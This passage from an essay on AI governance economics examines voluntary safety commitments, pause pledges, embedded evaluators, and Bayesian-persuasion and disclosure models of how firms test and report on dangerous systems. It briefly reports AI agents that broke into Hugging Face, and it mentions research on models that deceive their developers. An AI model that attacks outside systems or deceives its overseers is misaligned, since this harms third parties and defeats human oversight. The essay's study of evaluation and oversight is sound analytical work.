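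A firm that regrets its promise can also change it, and it usually loses less by openly rewriting a policy than by secretly breaking one. If a dangerous firm loses 3 in reputation by rewriting its promise but gives up 10 by keeping it, it will rewrite, however large the penalty for a breach. A regulator who had to approve each release could take the rewrite as a warning and block the system. Where releases need no approval, as under the European AI Act, the rewrite may free the firm to go ahead.

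### The 2023 White House commitments

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. These included red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws), securing model weights and reporting publicly. The companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments, and the White House set up no way to monitor them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, agreed in 75.6 percent of cases, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

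The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3, followed by Anthropic at 80.0, Google at 76.7 and Microsoft at 73.3, while Apple scored 13.3. Eleven companies scored zero for the security of their model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent for that commitment. Its results section gives 22.9, which can't be right, because with eleven zeros and no score above 66.7 the average is at most about 21.

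A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and most of the commitments didn't oblige companies to publish any. A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores the same as one that doesn't protect them. Some high scores are also uninformative. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those without audio or image models passed automatically.

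The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed what the companies did. Rishi Bommasani, one of the paper's authors, said a year earlier in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) that it was unclear whether companies would have taken the same measures anyway. For instance, every company published its models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising.

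A regulator could learn almost nothing about a firm from its signature alone. Apple and OpenAI signed the same text, yet their scores were 70 points apart. The scores are also limited as predictors. A year and a half later, the company with the best score had its agents break into Hugging Face.

In 2023, several AI firms made a more specific pledge to give Britain's AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether it had shared any before.

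### Pledges to pause

Some firms went further and published conditional commitments to stop if a model reaches a certain capability before certain safeguards are ready. But a firm that writes its own test can choose an easy one. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends releasing such commitments early and improving them later, as software companies do with products. He concedes that the commitments are often vague and thinly justified. He argues that rigorous risk management could take decades to arrive, and that critics should instead ask how often firms revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions.

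Karnofsky's argument is reasonable for a firm that is still working out what to do. But if everyone expects the firm to revise a promise, a regulator can't rely on that promise to predict what the firm will do when keeping it becomes expensive.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires of itself as its models improve. The policy included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

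Adding a competitor to the running example, which has only one firm, shows the case for this change. If a rival would release an equally dangerous system anyway, society suffers the harm of 40 whether or not the first firm pauses, so that firm would lose 10 by pausing and prevent no harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a broader argument of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

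But the new condition is much harder to check. Whether Anthropic has a significant lead depends on how its unreleased models compare with its rivals', which no outsider knows and Anthropic can only estimate. Removing the pledge may also signal that Anthropic was not sure its safeguards would always be ready in time, since a firm that was sure would have lost nothing by keeping the pledge.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

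In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). This could make its other promises easier to check. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. His reasons for the commitment were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September.

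If evaluators raise the chance of discovering a breach from 0.1 to 0.5, the penalty needed to deter one falls from 100 to 20. A firm with something to hide therefore loses more by letting evaluators in than other firms do, so letting them in is evidence of good conduct. The pledge to do so is much weaker evidence, because it required no immediate sacrifice and two rivals made it almost at once.

The firms became more guarded when they negotiated the terms. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed their editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied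 that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. More than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had asked firms not to use evaluators with whom they have other significant business. By the end of November, Amodei had written that work with embedded evaluators had begun.

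On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

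Critics say this is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the evaluators' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but notes that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling a later, weaker accord with the White House, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He suspects the company is retreating from the pledge.

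Both firms have done something new since September, but neither has yet shown that it gives evaluators the same access as an employee. The only visible penalty for this shortfall has been criticism.

### Why firms go beyond the law

A regulator can learn more from a voluntary measure if it knows why the firm took it. Economists have two opposing explanations, both from studies of pollution, where firms often do more than the law requires.

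In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) argues that a firm may exceed an environmental standard to bring about a stricter one. In his model, two firms know what a cleaner technology costs and the government doesn't. One firm can always use it more cheaply than its rival, so that firm would gain from a law requiring the technology, because the rival's costs would rise more than its own. It would gain whether the technology is cheap or expensive, so the government can't simply take its word that compliance is cheap. The firm has to show this by adopting the technology before the law requires it.

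The table gives one of Denicolò's numerical examples, rescaled so that each firm earns 100 when neither uses the clean technology.

| Profit per period | If the technology is cheap | If it is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient firm, if it alone adopts | 100 | 56 |
| Efficient firm, if the law makes both adopt | 156 | 127 |
| Rival, if the law makes both adopt | 25 | 14 |

If the technology is expensive, the efficient firm loses 44 by adopting it early and gains 27 later if a strict law follows. The model can weight the later period more or less than the first, for example because it lasts longer. If the later period counts for less than about 1.65 times the first, the firm adopts early only when the technology is cheap, and the government can respond to early adoption with a strict law. If it counts for more, the firm sometimes adopts early even when the technology is expensive, just as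 a dangerous firm sometimes imitates a safe one in the running example. The government then sometimes passes a law that does more harm than good.

Denicolò cites the oil company Arco, which developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked California to base its new standard on it. Arco supported the rules that the state adopted in 1992, although the industry association strongly opposed them, and the industry became more concentrated afterwards. DuPont, which held patents on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, broke with other producers of those chemicals in the mid-1980s and lobbied for tighter limits. Urpelainen's *Frontrunners and Laggards* models a similar motive, with firms acting early to bring about rules that keep new competitors out. The regulator benefits too, because it gets a better estimate of what compliance costs.

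Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that firms restrain themselves to prevent regulation. Winning a new law takes time and money, so the public won't campaign for one if firms have already given it enough of what it wants. Suppose a full set of safeguards is worth 5 to the public and costs a firm 4, and a campaign for a law requiring them would cost the public 3. The public would campaign, for a net gain of 2. But if the firm voluntarily adopts 40 percent of the safeguards, the public already has 2 of the 5, and the law would add only 3, which just covers the cost of the campaign. The firm spends 1.6 instead of 4. If the campaign cost only 1, the firm would have to adopt 80 percent of the safeguards to prevent it.

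The public is no worse off in this example, and *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off once the costs of influencing policy are included. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals when membership in conservation groups, their measure of the threat of regulation, was higher. But people who join such groups may also prefer to buy from cleaner firms, so the pattern could have another cause. Innes and Sam (2008) list other motives for self-regulation, including the hope of fewer inspections.

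Both accounts predict that a firm will take voluntary measures when a stricter law is possible. In Denicolò's account, a stricter law follows and the firm may lobby for it, whereas a firm trying to forestall regulation would prefer no law at all. If a firm campaigns for a law that is stricter than its own current practice and would burden its rivals, that is better evidence for Denicolò's account than the passage of a law. When a law passes, the firm may have tried to forestall it and failed, or only made it milder.

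Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 comes close to this. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It is also moving more than 100 staff to safety and related work. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will try waiting 14 days before using that model for research to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let officials block unsafe training. He would also leave states free to go further in many areas, and a firm that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for all this.

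Denicolò's account fits only if such a law would cost Anthropic's rivals more than it would cost Anthropic, and outsiders can't readily judge whether it would. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse the company of seeking regulation for its own advantage. His own explanation is that when one firm shows responsible practices are workable, others face pressure to adopt them, partly because firms compete for staff. Neither economic model includes a firm that cares about the harm itself.

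The delay is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's next system is safe, even though waiting hurts the firm. A firm that had found a serious danger would also want more time, and might lose less by waiting than a firm with nothing to fix. Amodei anticipated this reading and said that no security incident prompted the decision, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The delay is better evidence of how much a firm loses by waiting, since it suggests that a leading firm can bear a six-week wait. Even that is uncertain, because outsiders can't tell whether training would have begun in November. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has little choice.

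The White House accord of September 2026 looks more like an attempt to forestall regulation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to monitor their systems and work with outside auditors, in a document that signaled there would be no regulation for now. But CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says the president was already unwilling to impede the industry, so there may have been no regulation to forestall. The companies' motives would be easier to judge if Congress took up a bill that made the same promises binding, because each company would then have to support it, oppose it or try to weaken it.

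## Firms that choose their own test in advance

A firm can also promise to run a particular test on its system and publish the result, whatever it is. If the promise is binding, the regulator gets honest evidence, but its value depends on who designed the test.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave this problem its name and standard model. A sender (here the firm) commits to a test before anyone knows the result. The receiver (here the regulator) sees the test and its result, updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and acts. The sender cannot alter or hide the result, so it can influence the receiver only through its choice of test.

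The costly safeguards and promises discussed earlier revealed a firm's type because they cost a dangerous firm more than a safe one. A test in this model costs nothing and informs the regulator only through its result. The model also differs from voluntary disclosure, in which a firm sees its results before deciding what to publish. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, notes that persuasion gives the sender more power to commit than costly signaling or voluntary disclosure does. This section also drops the usual assumption that the firm knows from the start whether its system is dangerous. The firm chooses the test before it knows this, for instance before training.

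Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 innocent ones. It incriminates 60 percent of defendants, and the judge convicts them all because half are guilty. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but she can't do better than follow its results. She is right 70 percent of the time, as she would be if she acquitted everyone.

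### The firm's best test

In the running example, the regulator allows a system if the probability of danger is at most 0.2, and the prior is 0.3. The firm wants approval with either type, so its test should pass every safe system. Let x be the share of dangerous systems that also pass. After a pass, the probability of danger is

0.3x / (0.7 + 0.3x).

The firm gains from a larger x until this probability reaches 0.2, at x = 7/12. The system then passes with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 7/12 = 0.875.

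| Test | Belief after a pass | Chance of approval | Firm's profit | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes no dangerous system | 0 | 0.7 | 7 | 7 |
| Passes 7 in 12 dangerous systems | 0.2 | 0.875 | 8.75 | 0 |
| Passes 2 in 3 dangerous systems | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No other test would earn the firm more. The regulator's beliefs must average to the prior of 0.3. If the regulator approves with probability q, its belief is at most 0.2 when it approves and at most 1 when it doesn't, so 0.3 ≤ 0.2q + (1 − q), which means q is at most 0.875. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender can't gain more from any other form of communication, so the firm can't earn more than 8.75 however it informs the regulator.

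Society gets 0.7 × 10 − 0.175 × 40 = 0, the same as if the regulator had blocked everything without a test. The firm kept its promise and published a true result, and the regulator interpreted it correctly, but the test still doesn't help the regulator because a pass only just justifies approval.

A higher detection rate doesn't solve the problem if the firm chooses the rate. The firm's test catches 5 in 12 dangerous systems, which is the rate above which a test has value for the regulator. If the harm were 400 instead of 40, the regulator would allow a system only if the probability that it was dangerous were below about 0.024. The firm would then choose a test that catches about 94 percent of dangerous systems, and society would still get 0.

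Liability may not change the firm's choice either. If each dangerous release cost the firm 6 in damages, the firm would still earn 4 per release, so it would choose the same test. Only damages above 10 would make it prefer a test that catches every dangerous system.

### Committing to acts instead of tests

A firm may also commit to how it will act on what it learns. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2025), in *Signaling with Commitment*, study a sender that fixes in advance how its actions will depend on its type. The receiver sees the rule and the action, but not the type. Unlike a test result, the action also affects the sender's payoff directly.

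In the launch-plan example, a broad launch earns the firm 12 with a safe system and 8 with a dangerous one, but the regulator blocked every plan. Suppose the firm instead commits to file for a broad launch whenever its system is safe and in 7 of 12 cases when it is dangerous, and for a narrow launch otherwise. When the regulator sees a broad plan, it then puts the probability of danger at 0.2 and allows the launch. The firm expects 0.7 × 12 + 0.175 × 8 = 9.8, and society again gets 0. A firm that knows its system is dangerous would rather file for a broad launch every time, so something has to hold it to the rule. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr suggest institutions, contracts, reputation or algorithms.

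Such commitment can also help outsiders. In the paper's example, an organization handles internal complaints. It can dismiss a complaint or provide a costly remedy, and confidentiality rules prevent it from explaining its decision. Suppose 60 percent of complaints are unfounded. Dismissing a complaint is worth 1 to the organization, and providing a remedy is worth 0. Outsiders impose a penalty of 0.5 for a dismissal unless they are at least 80 percent sure the complaint was unfounded.

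Without commitment, the organization dismisses every complaint, is penalized each time and gets a payoff of 0.5. If it can commit, it provides a remedy for 5 in 8 valid complaints, which is a quarter of all complaints. Then 80 percent of the complaints it dismisses are unfounded, so it avoids the penalty and its average payoff is 0.75. It would provide no remedies if 90 percent of complaints were unfounded, because outsiders would accept every dismissal. It would also provide none if only 30 percent were unfounded, because avoiding the penalty would take so many remedies that it would be better off dismissing everything and being penalized.

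Warnings from an AI firm's staff could work similarly, with the firm halting training as the remedy. A firm that commits to a procedure for handling warnings may halt training for some valid ones, even though it would ignore them all if it decided case by case.

Letting the organization publish more can make matters worse. If it could also report which complaints were valid, it would admit that a quarter of them were, dismiss every complaint and incur the penalty only on the valid ones. It would get 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, and nobody would receive a remedy. A regulator therefore can't assume that more publication will make firms act on warnings.

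Boleslavsky and Shadmehr also ask when a sender that can commit to a test needs to commit to its acts as well. Committing to a test is enough only if, after each result, every type still possible would be willing to take the planned act. This condition holds in the launch-plan example because, after the firm passes its best test, both types would file for a broad launch if the regulator treated a narrow one as a sign of danger. If types insist on different acts, the sender does better by also committing to its acts.

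### When the regulator sets the standard of proof

The regulator gained nothing from the firm's best test because it accepted any evidence that made approval barely worthwhile. It can do better by committing to a stricter standard of proof, which lowers the highest probability of danger it will accept after a pass. The firm then designs its test to meet that standard exactly.

| Highest accepted probability of danger | Dangerous systems that pass | Firm's profit | Society's payoff |
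|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 8.75 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 7.78 | 3.89 |
| 0.05 | 12% | 7.37 | 5.53 |
| 0 | 0% | 7 | 7 |

With a standard of 0, the strictest, the regulator accepts only a fully revealing test. The firm complies because it would rather earn 7 than nothing, and the regulator gets the full value of the information. The firm earns only 1.75 less than it would with its own best test.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information Bargaining* that work on persuasion has confused the sender's advantage from having information with its advantage from making the first offer. When the receiver commits first in their version, it can announce that it will ignore the sender unless the sender reports honestly. They tested this by having two AI models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, play persuasion games. In o3's repeated games, a sender who always proposed first took about 0.66 of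 a possible 0.67. When the players took turns proposing, the final proposer averaged 0.49. This is weak evidence about regulators, because the researchers instructed the models to be rational and self-interested and ran each setting only 12 times.

A firm may doubt that the regulator will keep to its standard. Suppose the regulator has said it will accept only a fully revealing test, and the firm commits to one that passes half of all dangerous systems. Society would get 7 − 0.15 × 40 = 1 if the regulator allowed the systems that pass and 0 if it refused them, and the firm would earn 8.5 if the regulator allowed them. Lin and colleagues reply that refusing can be rational in repeated dealings, because a receiver who refuses now may get more honest reports later. A regulator that deals with the same few AI firms every year has this reason to refuse, although its successors or its government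 may be less patient.

A regulator could also limit the share of systems it approves. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) describes a receiver who commits to a quota and a minimum standard, lets the sender pick any test it can run, and approves the strongest results first until the quota is full. With a 70 percent quota in the running example, the firm would earn 7 from either its own best test or a fully revealing one, so it would gain nothing by letting dangerous systems pass. But to set the right quota, the regulator needs to know what share of systems is safe.

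Strict standards can leave society worse off when testing is expensive. Suppose a test that catches every dangerous system costs the firm 9, while one that catches 80 percent costs 4. If the regulator requires the perfect test, the firm expects 7 − 9 = −2, so it abandons the system and society gets 0. With the 80 percent test, the firm expects 7.6 − 4 = 3.6 and society gets 4.6, before counting the cost of the test.

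*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) analyzes this problem for drugs. A company pays for research whose results are public, and it can give up at any time. If research were free and delay did no harm, an evaluator that committed to a standard would get full information. When research costs money and delay does harm, the evaluator does best to commit to a more lenient standard than it would apply if it decided as the evidence came in. Because the company pays, an evaluator that hasn't committed keeps asking for more research, and a company that expects this gives up sooner.

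Henry and Ottaviani find that when research or delay is costly enough, society does better if the company decides when to stop testing and makes a single request, which the evaluator must accept or reject on the evidence presented. Their measure of social welfare counts the company's profit in full, along with the evaluator's payoff. American drug law instead gave regulators more control after disasters. Congress required safety data before sale in 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, and strengthened control over drug trials in 1962, after thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad.

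### Thresholds in firms' own safety frameworks

AI firms' safety frameworks resemble these models. The firm chooses both the tests for dangerous capabilities and how it will respond to the results, so a framework combines persuasion with a commitment to particular actions.

In the theory, a sender can't change a rule once it has announced it, but in February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. While outsiders believed the pledge, they could take a release as evidence that Anthropic considered its safeguards adequate. After the removal, the reason for a release might also have been that a competitor was close behind.

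The theory suggests that a firm that wanted only to reassure outsiders would set its thresholds so that almost no safe model fails and dangerous models pass as often as outsiders will tolerate. This doesn't show that Anthropic or any other firm has done so. A test may miss dangerous models because nobody yet knows how to build a better one, and a firm that cares about the harm itself would want a stricter test. A regulator that sees only a published pass can't tell which case applies. It needs an estimate of how often a dangerous model would pass, which requires someone to examine the test itself, as Transluce is doing with OpenAI's alignment tests.

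### Known priors, binding tests and repeated runs

The firm could set its test at the regulator's cut-off only because it knew the regulator's prior. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, studies senders and receivers who start from different beliefs. In the running example, suppose the firm's own prior is 0.3 but it thinks the regulator's is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.4. If the firm lets 7 in 12 dangerous systems pass, a regulator with a prior of 0.4 will block the system even after a pass, so the firm expects only about 4.4. If it lets 3 in 8 pass, either regulator will approve and the firm expects about 8.1, so it chooses this stricter test. If 0.3 is the correct prior, society gets 2.5 instead of 0, so a regulator can gain by being hard to predict.

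Contrary to the model's assumption, the firm may also already know its type when it chooses the test. The regulator can then draw conclusions from the choice. In one equilibrium, both types choose the test that passes 7 in 12 dangerous systems, because the regulator would treat any other choice as a sign of danger. In another, the regulator treats any test that is not fully revealing as a sign of danger, so both types choose the fully revealing test and society gets 7. A public standard of proof could help bring about the second equilibrium.

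Whether the test is binding depends on the institutions around it. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the accused, and that major medical journals consider a randomized trial only if its researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A similar register for AI safety tests would make it harder for firms to change a test or hide a bad result. But a firm could register the test that passes 7 in 12 dangerous systems and run it exactly as planned, and the regulator would still learn nothing useful.

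Without a register, a firm can run the same test several times and report only the best result. Suppose it runs its best test twice, and the results are independent for a given type of system. A dangerous system then passes at least once with probability 1 − (5/12)², or about 0.83. A regulator who believes there was only one run will approve after a reported pass, and society will get about −2.9. A regulator who knows about the second run will block the system, because the probability of danger after a reported pass is about 0.26.

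The firm can recover by designing a stricter test. If each run passes only about 35 percent of dangerous systems, two runs give a dangerous system the original 7 in 12 chance of at least one pass. The regulator approves again, the firm earns 8.75 and society gets 0.

In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) prove that this can work even when the receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender ran. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer wants it only if at least 75 percent sure that it is good. A seller who committed to a single public test would choose one that a third of bad products pass. If the seller instead has an even chance after each test of being able to run another, it chooses a test that only a fifth of bad products pass, repeats it as often as it can, and shows the buyer a pass if it gets one. A third of bad products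 still end up with a pass, and the seller does as well as it would with the single public test.

The result holds in the equilibrium that is best for the sender, if the sender can always run at least one test and can't forge results, and if the receiver allows correctly for hidden runs. A regulator that can't make that allowance would benefit from a rule requiring firms to report every run, because it would no longer approve systems on misleading evidence. To gain more than 0 in the running example, the regulator would also have to influence which test the firm runs.

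## Disclosure, silence and the incentive to test

A rule that makes firms report every test run assumes that they would otherwise hide bad results. Two papers from 1981 explain why hiding them may not help. If a firm with good results can prove them at no cost, outsiders can assume that unreported results are bad, and no law has to require disclosure. Few of the conditions for this argument hold in frontier AI. Worse, a law that only requires firms to disclose what they know can lead them to find out less.

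### How silence gives a firm away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes of up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie about it, but may say as little as he likes. If he promises on the label that a box holds at least six apples, a buyer can conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer can conclude that a box with no label is empty.

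Suppose sellers of two products that differ in quality made the same statement. Buyers would pay something between what the two products are worth, so the seller of the better one would earn more by proving its quality. The best of the remaining sellers would then have the same reason to speak up, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain. Economists call this unraveling. It only requires buyers to work out who would profit from silence, so it can happen without competition and even if buyers have no experience with the seller. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) likewise finds that buyers expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavorable.

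In the running example, suppose every firm has proof of its system's type. A firm with a safe system shows the proof and earns 10. A firm that shows nothing must have a dangerous system, so the regulator blocks it. Society gets the full 7 without an audit, a fine or a duty to disclose.

Grossman concludes that a legal duty to disclose adds nothing when disclosure is free, and that a broad one may do harm. A seller who fears lawsuits over omissions will disclose so much irrelevant material that buyers may be unable to tell good products from bad. He allows that a duty might help when buyers don't know what to ask, which is roughly the position of a regulator that doesn't know which internal models exist. He also urges extreme caution about his policy conclusion, because the result fails when disclosure is costly.

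The argument holds only if the firm has evidence and the regulator knows that it does. Disclosing the evidence must be free, and the regulator must be able to check it. The regulator must also be suspicious enough of silence, and the firm must gain from disclosing good news.

### Where the argument breaks down

Some firms have no evidence to show. Ronald Dye modeled this problem in 1985 with a seller who only sometimes receives information, so outsiders can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding something or has nothing to disclose. Suppose 60 percent of the safe firms and 60 percent of the dangerous firms in the running example can prove their system's type. Safe firms with proof make up 42 percent of all firms, and the regulator allows their systems. The silent firms are the 28 percent that are safe but can't prove it and the 30 percent that are dangerous. A silent firm's system is therefore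 dangerous with probability 0.30 / 0.58, or about 0.52. The regulator blocks all the silent firms' systems, including the 28 percent that are safe, and its payoff falls from 7 to 4.2.

A duty to disclose wouldn't help here. Dangerous firms that can prove their systems are dangerous would have to say so, but the firms still silent would be dangerous with probability 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3, the same as the prior, so the regulator would still block them. The duty helps only if the regulator would allow a system it knows nothing about, as it would at a prior of 0.1. The table assumes that safe firms disclose whenever they can and that firms obey the duty.

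| Prior probability of danger | Firms with evidence | Society's payoff without a duty | With a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 5 | 7 |

When the prior probability that a firm is dangerous is 0.1 and 60 percent of firms have evidence, a duty to disclose helps safe firms that can't prove they are safe. Without the duty, firms that know they are dangerous also stay silent, and the regulator blocks every silent firm. When only half of firms have evidence, the regulator allows silent firms with or without the duty, and the duty removes the firms that know they are dangerous from that group.

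A firm obeys the duty to disclose only if the penalty for hiding evidence is large enough. In the second row's case, suppose a firm that hides proof of danger expects to pay 4, whether or not the regulator allows its system. If every firm with such proof disclosed it, the regulator would allow every silent system, and a firm that hid its proof would earn 10 − 4 = 6. In equilibrium, 5 in 6 of the firms with proof of danger hide it, and the regulator allows 40 percent of silent systems. Society gets 5.4, the same as without a duty, and would get 7.4 only if the expected penalty were at least 10.

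A penalty can even reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies a seller who owes buyers damages if he knew an estimate of an asset's value and didn't share it. The seller discloses less often when the damages rise or he is more likely to be caught. A likely reason is that buyers who can expect compensation will pay more for an asset without a disclosed estimate, which makes silence more profitable. An AI regulator doesn't collect damages in this way, so the result may not apply to AI regulation. But the penalty of 4 had a related effect in the example, where the regulator went from blocking every silent system to allowing 40 percent of them.

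Disclosure can also be costly, because test results may contain trade secrets or help attackers. A safe firm that would otherwise be blocked discloses only if doing so costs it no more than 10. If the cost is 12 for a quarter of safe firms, those firms stay silent and society loses 1.75 of the 7. Reporting confidentially to the regulator costs a firm less than publishing, but outside researchers then can't check the report for mistakes.

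If outsiders can't check the evidence itself, Grossman suggests that a seller can offer a warranty instead. A buyer who can't easily verify how well a car is built can still see when it breaks down. In the running example, a firm could promise to pay 11 if its system turned out to be dangerous. A safe firm would risk nothing by promising this, but a dangerous one would lose more than the 10 it earned, so refusing to promise would reveal that a firm was dangerous. This works only if the firm can pay and outsiders can trace the harm to its system. Grossman was surprised that warranties weren't more common, and noted that burglar alarm sellers don't usually sell theft insurance.

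Readers may also fail to be suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. What they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes.

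An experimental game differs from the work of a regulator with a professional staff. But the feedback that corrected receivers may be scarce in AI oversight, where a regulator can go years without learning what a silent firm knew. Suppose the prior probability of danger is 0.1 and 90 percent of firms have proof. A silent firm's system then has about a 0.53 chance of being dangerous. A suspicious regulator blocks silent firms' systems and gets a payoff of 8.1, while one that keeps to its prior allows all systems and gets 5. Misreading silence does more harm when more firms have proof, because a silent firm is then more likely to be hiding something.

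The last condition, that firms must benefit from good news, matters most when regulators are permissive. Grossman's seller gets a higher price for every extra apple, but a firm seeking approval gains nothing from better evidence if the regulator would allow its system anyway. At a prior of 0.1, all firms can stay silent and get approval, even if they have free proof. Society's payoff is then 5 instead of 9. In another equilibrium, safe firms disclose and the regulator blocks the rest, but even a tiny cost of disclosure gives safe firms a reason to prefer the equilibrium where everyone stays silent.

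### The choice not to know

So far chance has determined which firms have evidence, but in practice a firm decides what to test. Suppose the prior is 0.1, the firm doesn't know its system's type, and a free test would reveal it. The law requires the firm to disclose the result. If the firm doesn't test, the regulator allows the system and the firm earns 10. If it tests, it earns 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1, for an expected 9. It therefore doesn't test, and the regulator gets 5 instead of 9.

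The firm would avoid the test even if it could use the result to repair a dangerous system. If any repair cost 4, the firm would expect 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 from testing, which is less than the 10 it expects without testing. If repair is impossible, liability makes the firm test only when a dangerous release costs it more than 10, the same threshold as in the choice between tests.

With a prior of 0.3, the same duty to disclose does not discourage testing. The regulator blocks untested systems, so the firm earns nothing without a test and expects to earn 7 with one. The duty discourages testing only when the regulator would approve an untested system.

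Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favorable to mandatory disclosure. In his model, sellers who may choose what to disclose spend too much on acquiring information, and a duty to disclose is good for society. The difference is largely due to prices, which adjust for risk. Suppose an asset is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. A buyer who cares only about the average pays 9 for it untested. If the seller tests it and must disclose the result, he also gets 9 on average, so he has no reason to avoid the test, and he has a reason to run it if the result would let him make the asset more valuable. An AI firm in the running example, by contrast, gets full approval at a 10 percent chance of danger, as though the chance were zero, so a test can only cost it money.

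Shavell's conclusion also depends on what sellers know before they investigate. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome if sellers already know more about their assets than buyers do. An AI firm usually has some idea of a model's weaknesses from watching its staff use it, long before any formal test.

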